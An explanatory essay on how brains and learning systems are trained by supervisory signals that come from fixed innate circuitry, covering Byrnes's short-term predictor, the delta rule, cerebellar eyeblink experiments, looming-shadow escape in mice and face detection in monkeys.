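# How a learning system can be trained on ground-truth signals it does not compute itself

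## What a training signal is and where it has to come from

A learning system, whether a brain or a computer program, gets better at a task by changing its own internal connections, and it needs a signal to determine which changes are improvements. That signal has to be available before the system has learned anything. For example, golfers shout "Fore!" when a ball is heading towards someone, and sometimes the ball then hits that person in the face. Anyone who goes through this often enough starts to flinch involuntarily at the word itself. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 4. The "short-term predictor"*, Steven Byrnes (2022), a physicist turned AI safety researcher, asks what kind of algorithm produces this flinch. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities.

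The context is the set of inputs from which the brain has to predict the blow. It includes the shout, the look of the course, the posture of the body and many irrelevant inputs, and the learning algorithm has to find the useful ones by itself. The output is the command to flinch. The supervisory signal is the value that the learning rule treats as the correct output and compares with the actual output. Here it arrives with the blow, too late to protect the face, and indicates that the golfer should have flinched a moment earlier. After enough blows, the golfer has a predictor, which is a learned circuit or model that maps context to an estimate of a supervisory signal.

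The predictor is a poor source for its own supervisory signal. Before training, its response to the shout is arbitrary. If it also supplied the value that the learning rule compares with that response, the two would always match, the error would be zero and the predictor would never change. In Byrnes's account, the signal comes from circuitry that the genome specifies and that learning within a lifetime does not build. Signals from such circuitry are innate signals. This circuitry also has an easier task than the predictor, because it detects an impact that has already happened, while the predictor must detect signs of one that has not.

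Evolution could in principle skip learning here and wire a detector directly to the flinch. A patch that grows quickly in the visual field is a good sign of an approaching object, and a reflex to it would work from birth, before the animal had ever been hit. Byrnes thinks brains can have both this reflex and a learned predictor. But no ancestor evolved a reflex to an English word or to the low ceiling of a particular cave. The predictor can also use information that no reflex can, such as a golfer's awareness of playing golf. That awareness is a learned concept, a pattern that forms in the learner's internal model during learning and whose location and code are not fixed in advance. A crude signal that works from birth therefore ends up governing a reaction that depends on a concept learned later.

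### The right answer, a score, or the next input

Learning signals differ in how much information they contain. In supervised learning, the signal contains the right answer. If *y* is the output and *y\** is the supervisory signal, the learning rule can use the difference *y\** − *y*. The sign and size of that difference can be used to calculate, for every adjustable connection, whether strengthening or weakening it would have brought the output closer to *y\**. Engineers call this information the error gradient.

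In reinforcement learning, the learner does something and receives a reward, a number that rates what it did but doesn't show what would have rated higher. The learner has to try variations and keep the ones that score well, which usually takes many more attempts than supervised learning. Byrnes infers that evolution probably used supervised learning wherever a right answer was available. Often there isn't one. When a mathematician's attempt at a proof fails, for example, the correct next line doesn't exist in her brain or anywhere else, so at some level she can only use trial and error.

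In self-supervised prediction, the right answer is the next input. The learner predicts what it will see, hear or feel in the next fraction of a second, then compares that prediction with what it actually senses. A person who opens a closet door notices at once that somebody has oiled the hinge, because the brain was predicting a different sound and feel. This is a form of supervised learning whose targets need no separate labeling, and it provides far more data than any other training signal. Byrnes endorses a remark by the computer scientist Yann LeCun that compares such prediction to the bulk of a cake, other supervised learning to the icing and reinforcement learning to the cherry.

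Prediction error comes from outside the learner, needs no special detector and never runs out, but it fails when the learner has to choose what to do. Someone who predicts that she will sing, and then sings, is just as correct as if she had predicted that she would dance and then danced, so prediction error can't be used to choose between the two. On the golf course, a person who predicts that she will stand still, and does, has made no error about her own behaviour even if the ball hits her. Some other signal has to mark one action as better than another, and Byrnes assigns that role to innate circuitry.

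### What "ground truth" means

A supervisory signal that comes from outside the learner is called ground truth, a term that can mislead because it means only that the learning rule treats the signal as correct. Suppose the circuit that registers blows also fired whenever a strong gust of wind hit the face. The predictor would learn to flinch at whatever comes before gusts, and it would be improving by the learning rule's only standard, whether or not flinching at gusts helped the animal. If it didn't help, natural selection could alter the circuit, but only over many generations.

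Accounts of learning in the brain often don't explain where the training signal comes from. Byrnes's chief example is the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. Neuroscientists widely agree that it does supervised learning, and a common explanation is that its synapses change after a "motor error". Byrnes objects that a movement is an error only by some standard, and something in the brain has to apply that standard. He proposes instead that the cerebellum predicts signals that will arrive anyway, from the cortex or from the nerves of a limb, and sends them on early. The real signal arrives a fraction of a second later and serves as the ground truth, so nothing has to judge the movement. Miall, Weir, Wolpert and Stein made a very similar proposal in 1993. Byrnes has run no simulations and calls his version just an idea, so it should be treated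 as tentative neuroscience, but his objection to "motor error" is valid even if the theory is wrong.

It is easy to say what computes the signal for a blow to the face, but much harder for shame. An essay on Byrnes's work in Asterisk magazine describes a researcher who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. The essay attributes the unpleasantness largely to a negative signal from innate circuitry, but that circuitry contains no detector for scientists, admiration or professional mistakes. The central question is therefore which signals something other than the learner can compute, and how those signals can train the learner to respond to things that only the learner can recognise.

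### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes begins his answer by dividing the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem (*Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems*). The learning subsystem takes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The steering subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the genome specifies most of its circuitry. Byrnes compares the contents of the steering subsystem to what programmers call business logic, the part of a program that implements particular requirements case by case. For example, the steering subsystem raises goosebumps when the body is cold. When the body is short of food, it produces hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, and cuts back on growth and fertility.

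Some of these rules act on the body directly. Mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run, which is useful for dangers too deadly to learn about by experience. Other rules send supervisory signals and rewards to the learning subsystem. Byrnes thinks these are the main reason broadly similar learning algorithms produce squirrels that bury nuts and humans who seek status, much as one game-playing algorithm can master chess or Go depending on its reward.

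The steering subsystem has no direct access to what the learning subsystem has learned, because the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will come to represent a given concept, such as Byrnes's examples of debt, popularity and soy sauce. Anyone who claims that an innate signal responds to such a concept needs to explain how it could.

The division rests on Byrnes's claim, in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 2. "Learning from scratch" in the brain*, that part of the brain learns from scratch. This means that its outputs are at first no more useful to the animal than random ones, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. An artificial neural network with random initial weights learns from scratch in this sense, and so does a blank flash drive. The claim still allows genes to specify the learning algorithms, the large-scale wiring and the learning rates,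 and Byrnes would accept 50,000 different algorithms in 50,000 patches of cortex. The lessons also don't have to come from the environment. Byrnes imagines a bird that hatches with circuitry that can rate a song but without knowing how to sing one. It would learn to sing from scratch, by trial and error, and people would still rightly call its song innate.

A change in the brain is not enough to qualify, either. One circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive after it repeatedly wins fights. Byrnes regards this kind of change as little more than a counter, a single adjustable value in a circuit that the genome otherwise specifies.

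### How secure the hypothesis is

Byrnes presents learning from scratch as a hypothesis, though he is quite confident of it. His evidence is mostly indirect. The cortex looks similar enough from place to place to suggest one general learning algorithm with local variations. The fine wiring at the input of the cerebellum seems to be partly random, and circuits downstream of random wiring can become useful only by learning. He is most persuaded by having spent years trying to explain facts of neuroscience and psychology under this assumption without getting stuck. That is a reason for him to continue, but only a weak one for anyone else.

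Newborns should provide a more direct test. Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex does not yet control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth. But newborn behavior is hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns who stick out their tongues at an adult are imitating the adult or just responding to something interesting, since they also do it in response to flashing lights and bursts of music.

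Byrnes thinks that psychologists who believe evolution built specialised modules into the mind, such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides, would probably reject the hypothesis for the cortex. A commenter on his post objected that neurons in the cortex responded selectively to edges of a particular orientation even in animals that had never seen anything because researchers had sewn their eyelids shut. Byrnes acknowledges in a footnote that learning can begin before birth, perhaps from spontaneous waves of activity in the retina that act as substitute sensory data. He may be right, but if an early skill can come either from the brainstem or from learning in the womb, few observations of newborns could count against his hypothesis. Even the sympathetic essay in Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

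Much of the reasoning about training signals would still hold if the learning-from-scratch hypothesis turned out to be somewhat wrong. Another commenter suggested that evolution might preset some of a predictor's connections, so that it produces passable flinches from the first day and improves from there. Byrnes doubts that any part of the brain works this way, but he granted that the hypothesis would be false if one did. He replied that nearly all the information in the adult network would still come from learning, which would still need supervisory signals. The reasoning would be seriously weakened if the cortex started with ready-made concepts at predictable places, because fixed circuits could then connect to them directly and half of the central question would disappear.

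### Where the question came from

Byrnes published his series in the first half of 2022 and last revised it in January 2026. It is also available as a preprint, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. He is motivated by a practical problem, which he describes in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026). He argues that a machine built on the brain's principles would have a slot in its code for a reward function, and that programmers could put any function there, but that nobody yet knows which one would make the machine care whether people live or die.

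*Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Alex Turner, 2022) applies the same difficulty to people. Turner argues that the genome cannot directly make anyone afraid of death, because the brain forms the concept of death later, in a location that cannot be predicted. He relates his essay to Byrnes's discussion of social instincts in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022). Byrnes returned to the problem in a preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), which describes a person's whole understanding of the world as a large unlabeled data structure in which certain states, such as the one that represents an insult, must somehow trigger innate reactions.

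In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how symbols could mean anything in a system that manipulates them purely by their shapes. He answered that the names of basic categories have to rest on sensory representations. Byrnes's problem is instead how to connect a learned pattern to a fixed circuit that has to react to it. Solving either problem requires a starting point that learning has not already supplied.

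In *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft Over Sensorimotor Toil*, Cangelosi and Harnad simulated foragers that could learn a new category of mushroom either by trial and error, with feedback on each attempt, or by hearsay, from a description that combined categories they already had. Learning by hearsay worked better every time. But a description helps only a forager that already has the categories it mentions, and those categories can't all have come from other descriptions. The foragers had to learn their first categories by sorting mushrooms themselves and getting feedback on their mistakes.

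## Training a predictor on a signal from outside

Byrnes calls the simplest learner that can use such feedback a short-term predictor. It estimates a supervisory signal a fraction of a second before the signal arrives. In the golfer's case, the predictor receives the context as activity on many input lines and combines it into an output, a flinch of some strength. About half a second after the shout, the supervisory signal is high if the ball hits and low if it misses. The learning rule then uses the difference between that signal and the earlier output to change the connections from the lines that were active when the predictor produced the output.

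### The delta rule

A standard formula for this last step is the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff developed at Stanford University in 1960. Suppose each context line carries a number *x*, which is 1 when the line is active and 0 when it is silent. The line's connection to the output has an adjustable strength *w*, called its weight. The output *y* is the sum of the products *wx* over all the lines. When the supervisory signal *s* arrives, every weight changes as follows:

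*w* ← *w* + α(*s* − *y*)*x*

The learning rate α is a small number that sets the size of each step. All the lines share one error, *s* − *y*, but the rule multiplies this error by *x*, so only the weights of active lines change.

Suppose a predictor has two context lines, "on a golf course" and "heard a shout". Both weights start at 0, and α is 0.2. A ball hits the golfer after a shout, she plays a quiet hole, and then a ball hits her after another shout.

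| Trial | Golf course | Shout | Blow (*s*) | Output (*y*) | Error (*s* − *y*) | Golf-course weight afterwards | Shout weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.288 | 0.328 |

The first blow raises the weights of both lines equally, because both were active. On the quiet hole, the golfer flinches slightly although no blow comes, and the golf-course line loses weight. The shout line was inactive, so its weight stays the same. The second blow raises both weights by 0.128, which leaves the shout slightly ahead. If blows and quiet holes keep alternating, by trial 51 the shout has a weight of 0.93 and the golf course 0.05.

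The lines compete because they share one error. Suppose that, after this training, other players start to duck whenever someone shouts. Ducking is now as good a sign of a blow as the shout, but the shout already predicts the blow, so little error is left and the line for ducking gains almost no weight. Psychologists see the same effect in animals and call it blocking. Rescorla and Wagner explained it, among other findings, with a model of conditioning based on the same kind of error.

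### What the predictor ends up predicting

Each step of the delta rule reduces the squared error, (*s* − *y*)², on the current trial. If the same context *x* occurs many times, and a blow follows only sometimes, the average squared error splits into two parts:

E[(*s* − *y*)² | *x*] = Var(*s* | *x*) + (E[*s* | *x*] − *y*)²

Here E[*s* | *x*] is the average value of the signal in that context, and Var(*s* | *x*) measures how much the signal varies around that average. The predictor can't reduce the variance, only the other term, which reaches zero when *y* equals E[*s* | *x*]. If a blow follows three shouts in ten, the best output after a shout is 0.3.

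This formula does not include damage to the face, which the signal presumably evolved to track. If the circuit also fires at gusts of wind, more training only brings the output closer to an average that includes both blows and gusts.

A real predictor may also be unable to reach the average. Suppose a blow follows a shout on the golf course but never follows a shout in the street or a quiet moment on the course, and that these three situations are equally common. The best weights for the two lines are one third each, so the golfer makes two thirds of a flinch when a ball is coming and one third of a flinch in each harmless situation. The predictor can't do better because it can only add the weighted lines together. A third line that is active only for "a shout while playing golf" would solve the problem, which is one reason learned concepts are useful as inputs.

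The average is the right target only if both kinds of mistake count equally. Byrnes points out that a learning rule can make larger changes after an unpredicted blow than after a needless flinch. If it weights the first kind of mistake nine times as heavily, the output settles at 0.5 in a context where a blow follows one time in ten. This would suit flinching, since a needless flinch does little harm.

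### Any input, but a known label

The delta rule treats its inputs and its label differently. Shuffling the context lines before training would put the weights on different wires, but the golfer would still flinch at the same moments. If the supervisory line were replaced with one that carries the taste of sugar, however, the system would learn to predict sugar.

The genome can therefore connect many input lines to a predictor without specifying what any of them will come to mean. Some lines will gain weight by coincidence, as the golf-course line did on trial 1, but training on later errors will remove it. Training will also give weight to a line that carries a useful learned concept, wherever that concept forms. No comparable process selects the supervisory line, which carries the label, so that line has to be the right one from the start.

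### How a synapse could do it

In the brain, the supervisory signal arrives after the activity that should have predicted it, so the brain needs a way to mark the connections that were active shortly before. In Byrnes's deliberately oversimplified picture, the brain tracks which context lines tend to fire 0.3 seconds before the supervisory signal and connects them to the output. He suggests that neurons could do this with a three-factor rule, in which a synapse's strength changes according to the activity and timing of the context, output and supervisory neurons.

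In the general form that Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, describe, joint activity of the neurons on either side of a synapse sets a temporary flag there, called an eligibility trace. The synapse changes only if a third factor arrives before the flag fades. *Meta-SpikePropamine*, a paper on learning in simulated networks of spiking neurons, gives an equation for the trace *e* that amounts to:

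*e* ← γ*e* + *a* · *f*(input activity) · *g*(output activity)

The constant *a* sets how strongly new activity adds to the trace, *f* and *g* are functions of the activity on each side of the synapse, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the trace that survives each time step. In the simplest version, the weight changes by the trace multiplied by the third factor. If γ is 0.9 and each step lasts a tenth of a second, the trace of a shout still has 59 per cent of its strength when the ball lands half a second later, while a trace from a minute earlier has practically disappeared.

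The delta rule is close to a special case of a three-factor rule, in which the trace depends on the input alone and the third factor is the error *s* − *y*. Many three-factor theories use a less informative third factor, such as reward, surprise or novelty. The brain may also use different forms in different places. *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields* models learning in the hippocampus with a trace that depends only on the input neuron, and cites experimental results there that don't fit rules requiring both neurons to fire together. But all of these rules need a signal that arrives separately from the context.

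### Air puffs and climbing fibres

The cerebellum seems to receive context and labels through separate fibres. In the classical account reviewed in *Prediction signals in the cerebellum*, mossy fibres carry the context to granule cells, which pass it to the Purkinje cells, the output neurons of the cerebellar cortex. Climbing fibres carry the label, or teaching signal, from the inferior olive, a structure in the brainstem. When a climbing fibre fires, the Purkinje cell produces a complex spike, a burst that is easy to tell apart from the simple spikes driven by the context inputs. Byrnes estimates that the human cerebellum contains about 300,000 short-term predictors, based on dividing its 15 million Purkinje cells by 50, the approximate number that share a supervisory signal in mice.

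Researchers often test this account with eyeblink conditioning, in which they repeatedly follow a neutral cue with a puff of air to the eye until the animal blinks before the puff arrives (*Purkinje cells in eyeblink conditioning*). For decades, much of the causal evidence that climbing fibres provide the teaching signal for this blink came from lesions, drugs and electrical currents, which also disturb the rest of the circuit. A rival theory held that the signal comes from the Purkinje cells' own simple spikes, which change during corrective movements, so the cells' output would help to supply the label it is trained on.

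In *Climbing fibers provide essential instructive signals for associative learning*, Silva, Ramírez-Buriticá and colleagues (2024) separated these possibilities by giving particular neurons light-sensitive proteins, so that a laser could switch those neurons on or off. Their mice walked on a treadmill with their heads fixed. In the standard procedure, a white light came on 300 milliseconds before the puff. Each session had 90 of these pairings and 10 trials with the light alone.

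In one experiment, the researchers replaced the air puff with laser stimulation of the climbing fibres. The laser caused no real blink, but over several days seven mice learned to close the eye when the cue light came on. By the end, they did so about as often as mice trained with puffs. Two control mice without the light-sensitive protein did not learn. When the researchers lengthened the delay between the cue light and the laser from 300 to 500 milliseconds, the mice blinked later too.

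The mice had learned to protect an eye from a puff, even though no puff ever followed the light. The formula for the expected signal predicts this result, because the light was a reliable sign of activity in the climbing fibres, and the learning rule works the same way when a laser causes that activity.

To test whether learning needs the climbing fibres, Silva and colleagues silenced them during real puffs in four mice. These mice failed to learn, while four controls learned normally. The mice with silenced fibres still blinked reflexively at the puff, so they could evidently feel it. The researchers also found by accident that, in six mice, the light-sensitive protein weakened the climbing fibres' response to puffs even with the laser off. These six mice couldn't learn from puffs, though mice with the same protein had learned from the laser. A fivefold smaller dose of the virus that delivered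 the protein restored learning from puffs.

The results counted against the rival theory. Directly stimulating Purkinje cells taught mice to blink, but they timed the learned blink to the start of the stimulation, regardless of whether their simple spikes rose or fell at that moment and of when the laser made them blink. When the researchers stimulated granule cells instead, six mice blinked and their simple spikes changed, but they learned nothing. Neither making the movement nor changing the predictor's ordinary output was enough to produce learning. The groups were small and the researchers were not blind to the conditions, but several different interventions support the same conclusion.

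### How far outside the signal comes from

In these experiments, the label comes from outside the Purkinje cells that learn from it. A puff excites the inferior olive, which sends the signal to those cells through climbing fibres. But the olive also receives input from the cerebellum. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of how the cerebellum works with other brain regions, the learned response increases inhibition of the olive, and this inhibition can cancel the excitation from a puff that the cerebellum has predicted. The climbing fibres would then carry something like the error *s* − *y* instead of the raw signal *s*.

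In *Principles of operation of a cerebellar learning circuit*, Herzfeld, Hall and colleagues (2020) use eye movements in monkeys and a model of the circuit to reach a similar conclusion, that feedback from the cerebellum shrinks the teaching signal and limits learning. *The Effect of Nucleo-Olivary Stimulation on Climbing Fiber EPSPs in Purkinje Cells* reports that stimulating the inhibitory pathway in ferrets made climbing-fibre responses less likely. The stimulation didn't reduce the number of impulses in the responses that still occurred, so it remains unclear how the brain encodes the size of an error.

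This subtraction is compatible with an outside label, since the delta rule performs the same one. Other findings are harder to fit into the classical account. *Delayed Complex Spike Response Evoked by Conditioned Stimulus Encodes Movement Onset Time* reports that two earlier studies found that, after training, complex spikes also appear about 80 milliseconds after the cue, before any puff. Heffley and Hull (2019), in *Classical conditioning drives learned reward prediction signals in climbing fibers*, found that climbing fibres in mice signalled rewards the animals had learned to expect. The teaching signal therefore carries some learned information and may be partly a prediction.

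Climbing-fibre signals also don't always cause learning. Kimpo, Rinaldi and colleagues (2014), in *Gating of neural error signals during motor learning*, studied the reflex that turns the eyes to compensate for head movements. Training to strengthen the reflex and training to weaken it produced equally strong signals in the same climbing fibres. Artificially stimulating those fibres could strengthen the reflex but failed to train it to weaken, so something else can apparently block the signal's effect. Some theorists reject the supervised account altogether, as in *A theory of cerebellar learning as spike-based reinforcement learning*. The eyeblink experiments show that an outside signal can train a predictor and that the brain normally needs such a signal for this task, but they don't show that every climbing fibre carries ground truth.

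### Teaching signals in the cortex

It is much less clear what carries a teaching signal in the cortex. A network with many layers also faces the credit assignment problem, which the two-line predictor avoids. Even if the network's error is known, it isn't obvious which neurons should become more active and which less. Chemicals such as dopamine deliver much the same signal to large groups of neurons. Artificial networks solve the problem with backpropagation, which calculates a separate correction for each connection.

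Mark Harnett's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked for neuron-specific signals of this kind in mice. According to MIT, *Nature* published the study in February 2026. *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, an earlier preprint by Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), describes the experiment in detail. The researchers chose eight or ten neurons in each mouse's cortex and randomly split them into two equal groups. Activity in one group turned a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle, and activity in the other turned it away. The mouse received sugar water if the pattern reached the target within 28 seconds. All six mice improved over two weeks, mainly by reducing activity in the neurons that turned the pattern away.

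The researchers also measured activity in the neurons' distal dendrites, the far branches where feedback from other areas is thought to arrive, and compared it with the amount expected from activity near the cell body. In all six mice, the dendrites of the helpful neurons were more active than expected and those of the opposing neurons less active while the pattern was moving towards the target, and the relationship reversed while it was moving away. When the researchers activated inhibitory cells in the top layer of the cortex, the difference between the two groups disappeared and the mice no longer learned properly.

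Because the researchers assigned the neurons at random, the genome can't have specified which ones needed which correction. The mouse's brain must have learned the opposite signs from the pattern on the screen and the sugar water. The taste of sugar may well be an innate signal in Byrnes's sense, but the tailored signals in the dendrites can't be. The experiment therefore provides evidence about how the cortex distributes a teaching signal after receiving it, but little evidence about where the ground truth originates. Francioni and colleagues leave open whether the dendritic signals come from other cortical areas, from chemicals such as dopamine or from local circuits.

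It is also unclear whether these signals drive learning or are only part of the processing that controls the task from moment to moment. The inhibitory cells were active throughout the task, and activating them made the neurons less active overall, which might itself have disrupted learning. The signals were also weak. A decoder using only the mismatch between dendrites and cell bodies predicted whether a trial would succeed with 57 per cent accuracy, against 50 per cent by chance. And the mismatch tracked whether the error was growing or shrinking, whereas standard backpropagation uses the error itself.

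### The predictor and the reflex

A hardwired reflex needs no label and works the first time. The mice in the eyeblink experiments blinked at their first puff of air, and they kept blinking at puffs when the researchers silenced the climbing fibres. According to *Cerebellar contribution to the regulation of defensive states*, learning to blink at a cue takes hundreds of trials. During those trials, the animal keeps getting air in its eye.

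Innate behaviour can also be more complicated than a blink. A commenter on Byrnes's post noted that newborn opossums climb into their mother's pouch and find a teat after less than two weeks of gestation. The commenter doubted that the brainstem and hypothalamus could manage this alone. Byrnes replied that infant rats apparently suckle normally after surgeons remove their cortex, and that a newborn might only need to follow a smell and turn at random when it hits an obstacle. That is plausible, though he admits that his judgment rests partly on a couple of videos of newborn mice. He also mentions that fruit flies may have the kind of partly preset predictor that he doubts exists in people, because some output neurons in one of their learning circuits receive extra inputs that bypass the circuit's random wiring.

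The predictor gains its advantage only after it has learned cues that evolution never provided for, such as the white light. It still depends on fixed circuitry for its label, and the same event can trigger the reflex and supply that label. In an untrained mouse, the puff triggers a blink and also excites the inferior olive, which begins training the mouse to blink before the puff.

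## What fixed circuits can detect, and how evolution selects them

A puff of air to the eye is easy to detect. Nerve endings in the surface of the eye respond to pressure and connect to the brainstem along a route that every mouse develops, so no mouse has to learn which fibres signal a touch to the eye. Any detector that supplies ground truth without learning needs an input like this, which arrives at a predictable place in a predictable code. Genes also have to be able to specify the calculation that turns the input into a signal. The signal can sometimes be wrong, but over many lives it has to correlate with something that affects reproduction.

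Byrnes argues that such a detector should have no adjustable parameters, because adjusting them would require a second signal to indicate when the detector was wrong, and that signal would then be the real ground truth. A predictor does have a supervisory signal, so more adjustable connections usually help it. Byrnes thinks the two tasks differ so much that he expects different parts of the brain to do them.

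### From body temperature to birds of prey

Signals about the state of the body are the easiest to build, because an animal already has sensors for regulating its temperature and water. A circuit only needs to compare a sensor's reading with a level that the genome sets. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) lists experiments in which researchers produced thirst, air hunger, itch or nausea in rodents by stimulating particular groups of cells. Even these sensors can give false readings. Capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies hot, opens the same protein channel as dangerous heat, so a cold chilli sauce can feel like a burn.

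Taste and smell take a little more machinery, but they rely largely on molecules binding to receptors. A gene can specify a receptor protein that sugar binds to, and the cell that carries this protein can send its signal to a fixed place in the brainstem. The circuit responds to anything that binds to the receptor, including saccharin, which provides no energy.

Sights and sounds are harder to detect because no single receptor responds only to a hawk, for example. The cells in the eye that respond to a hawk's shadow also respond to clouds, ceilings and the animal's own paws. A detector therefore has to combine signals from many cells across space and time, and genes have to specify how. This is feasible for a dark shape that grows quickly overhead, and perhaps for a rough arrangement of dark patches that resembles two eyes and a mouth. Byrnes strongly suspects that people also have an innate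 detector for speech sounds, though he says he could be wrong. But no detector could have evolved for the smell of one individual tree, an example Byrnes gives, because that tree matters only to the few animals that live near it.

### Why the brain might need two visual systems

Byrnes expects the steering subsystem to have its own sensory processing, separate from the cortex's. He assigns this role for vision to the superior colliculus, a structure in the roof of the midbrain that also helps to direct the eyes. He assigns it for taste to a cluster of neurons in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. The cortex also processes both senses. The neuroscientist David Linden has cited this duplication as an example of clumsy design by evolution, but Byrnes says he would deliberately build both systems into an artificial brain.

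His reason is that the visual cortex learns from scratch, so even if it learned a pattern for expanding dark blobs, the genome couldn't connect that pattern to the circuit that makes a mouse run. Fruit flies have a similar arrangement for smell. Odour signals go both to the mushroom body, which learns, and to the lateral horn, which Byrnes treats as part of the fly's steering subsystem.

Byrnes thinks the amygdala contains learned predictors, and a commenter asked him why it couldn't also contain the fixed detector. Byrnes replied that all visual input to the amygdala seems to pass through at least one stage of partly random wiring, which does little harm to a predictor but would ruin a fixed detector. This is a good reason to think the two are separate, but only experiments can show whether the colliculus works without the cortex.

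### Mice and looming shadows

Mice provide the clearest example of an unlearned visual detector. Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, put mice one at a time in a box with a computer monitor for a ceiling and a nest in one corner. After each mouse had explored for ten minutes, a black disc appeared directly above it. The disc grew from 2 to 20 degrees of the mouse's visual field in a quarter of a second and stayed at that size for another quarter second. This sequence repeated 15 times, with half-second pauses.

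Most of the ten mice in the first experiment ran to the nest, and the others froze. Three began to run less than 250 milliseconds after the disc appeared, before it had finished growing. The mice had never seen the disc before, so they couldn't have learned to run from it.

Whether mice escaped depended on the details of the pattern. When the researchers showed ten other mice a growing white disc, a shrinking white disc or a dark disc that faded in at a constant size, none ran within a second. A growing black disc on a screen below the floor produced no escapes either. At growth speeds from 0.35 to 350 degrees per second, mice escaped within a second only at 35. Such a specific response is hard to explain as general alarm at anything new.

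An innate response can still change with experience. Yilmaz and Meister moved their laboratory during the study and found that mice housed at Harvard always ran, while mice housed at Caltech sometimes froze. Narushima, Agetsuma and Nabekura (2022), in *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, found that 11 of 12 mice never escaped from a looming disc at 16 days old, a few days after their eyes had opened, though some froze or startled. On average, mice escaped in 18 per cent of trials at three weeks and 66 per cent at four weeks.

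Narushima and colleagues also kept 30 mice in darkness for the week between those two ages. These mice escaped on 22 per cent of trials and froze on 30 per cent. Another 12 mice, which spent the week in a lit box, escaped on 54 per cent and froze on 7.5 per cent. If startles are included, and assuming no trial was counted twice, both groups reacted on roughly three quarters of trials. The week of darkness therefore seems to have changed how the mice responded to the disc more than whether they detected it, and the researchers interpret their results the same way.

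Part of the detection happens in the eye. *Dendritic and parallel processing of visual threats in the retina* identifies a type of cell in the mouse retina that responds strongly to looming but not to related kinds of motion. According to *The neural circuits of innate fear*, a review, overhead shadows activate the superior colliculus, stimulating it produces defensive behaviour, and damaging it impairs defensive reactions to an approaching threat. *Visual cortex modulates the magnitude but not the selectivity of looming-evoked responses* (Zhao, Liu and Cang, 2014) reports that the visual cortex of awake mice affects how strongly the colliculus responds to looming, but not which patterns it responds to.

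The evidence supports the idea that mice have a looming detector that works without the cortex. These experiments connect the detector to escape, but they don't test whether it also trains a predictor, as the climbing-fibre experiments did for a puff of air.

### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Faces are harder to detect, and they matter more to Byrnes because many human social reactions might start with them. Sugita (2008, *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*) raised infant monkeys for 6 to 24 months without letting them see any faces. When he showed them photographs, they preferred both human and monkey faces to other objects, and they could tell individual faces apart within each species. After each monkey had then spent a month seeing faces of only one species, it could readily distinguish faces of that species but had great difficulty with the other. Sugita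 concluded that monkeys can process faces without having seen any, and that early experience then narrows this ability.

A later experiment at Harvard suggests the opposite. The New Statesman reported that Margaret Livingstone's group raised three macaques whose human carers wore gloves and welder's masks. The review *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* says that after a year the monkeys lacked the regions of temporal cortex that normally specialise in faces, but had the regions for hands, bodies and scenes, which they had seen. The missing face regions alone are compatible with Sugita's result, because a fixed detector outside the cortex could produce a preference for faces before the cortex had learned anything about them. But Livingstone's group also tracked where the monkeys looked, and found that they did not prefer faces, whereas normally raised monkeys did from an early age.

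The two studies disagree about the behaviour itself, and neither settles the matter. An innate preference might fade after months without use, so its absence by then would be weak evidence that it was never there. Sugita's monkeys may have preferred some feature that faces share with other attractive patterns. *Face processing in animal models*, a 2024 review, favours an innate mechanism, partly because of another study, of three-week-old macaques that had never seen faces. Three weeks is a better age to test the claim because a preference has had less time to develop or disappear.

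### Does the colliculus detect faces without the cortex?

If monkeys have an innate preference for faces, the superior colliculus is a plausible source. Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014), in *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, recorded from 605 neurons there, 216 of which responded to their images. The fastest responses were to three dark blobs on a bright oval. Blurring the images made no difference, as expected of a crude detector. Le, Le and colleagues (2020), in *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection*, proposed that the colliculus contains an innate system for detecting faces quickly.

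The most careful test so far supports the claim that this system is fast but casts doubt on its independence. Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023), in *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, recorded from 222 neurons in two adult macaques while the monkeys stared at a central point and pictures appeared to one side. The researchers used 30 pictures each of faces, bodies, hands, fruit or vegetables, and manufactured objects. They matched the five sets for contrast, size and fineness of detail, so that a response to something like brightness would not be mistaken for a response to faces.

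About half of the neurons distinguished between the categories 60 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and almost all of these responded most to faces. Face-selective areas of the temporal cortex usually take 80 to 100 milliseconds. A computer program that read the neurons' activity could tell faces from other objects with 80 per cent accuracy at 60 milliseconds and 92 per cent at 100 milliseconds.

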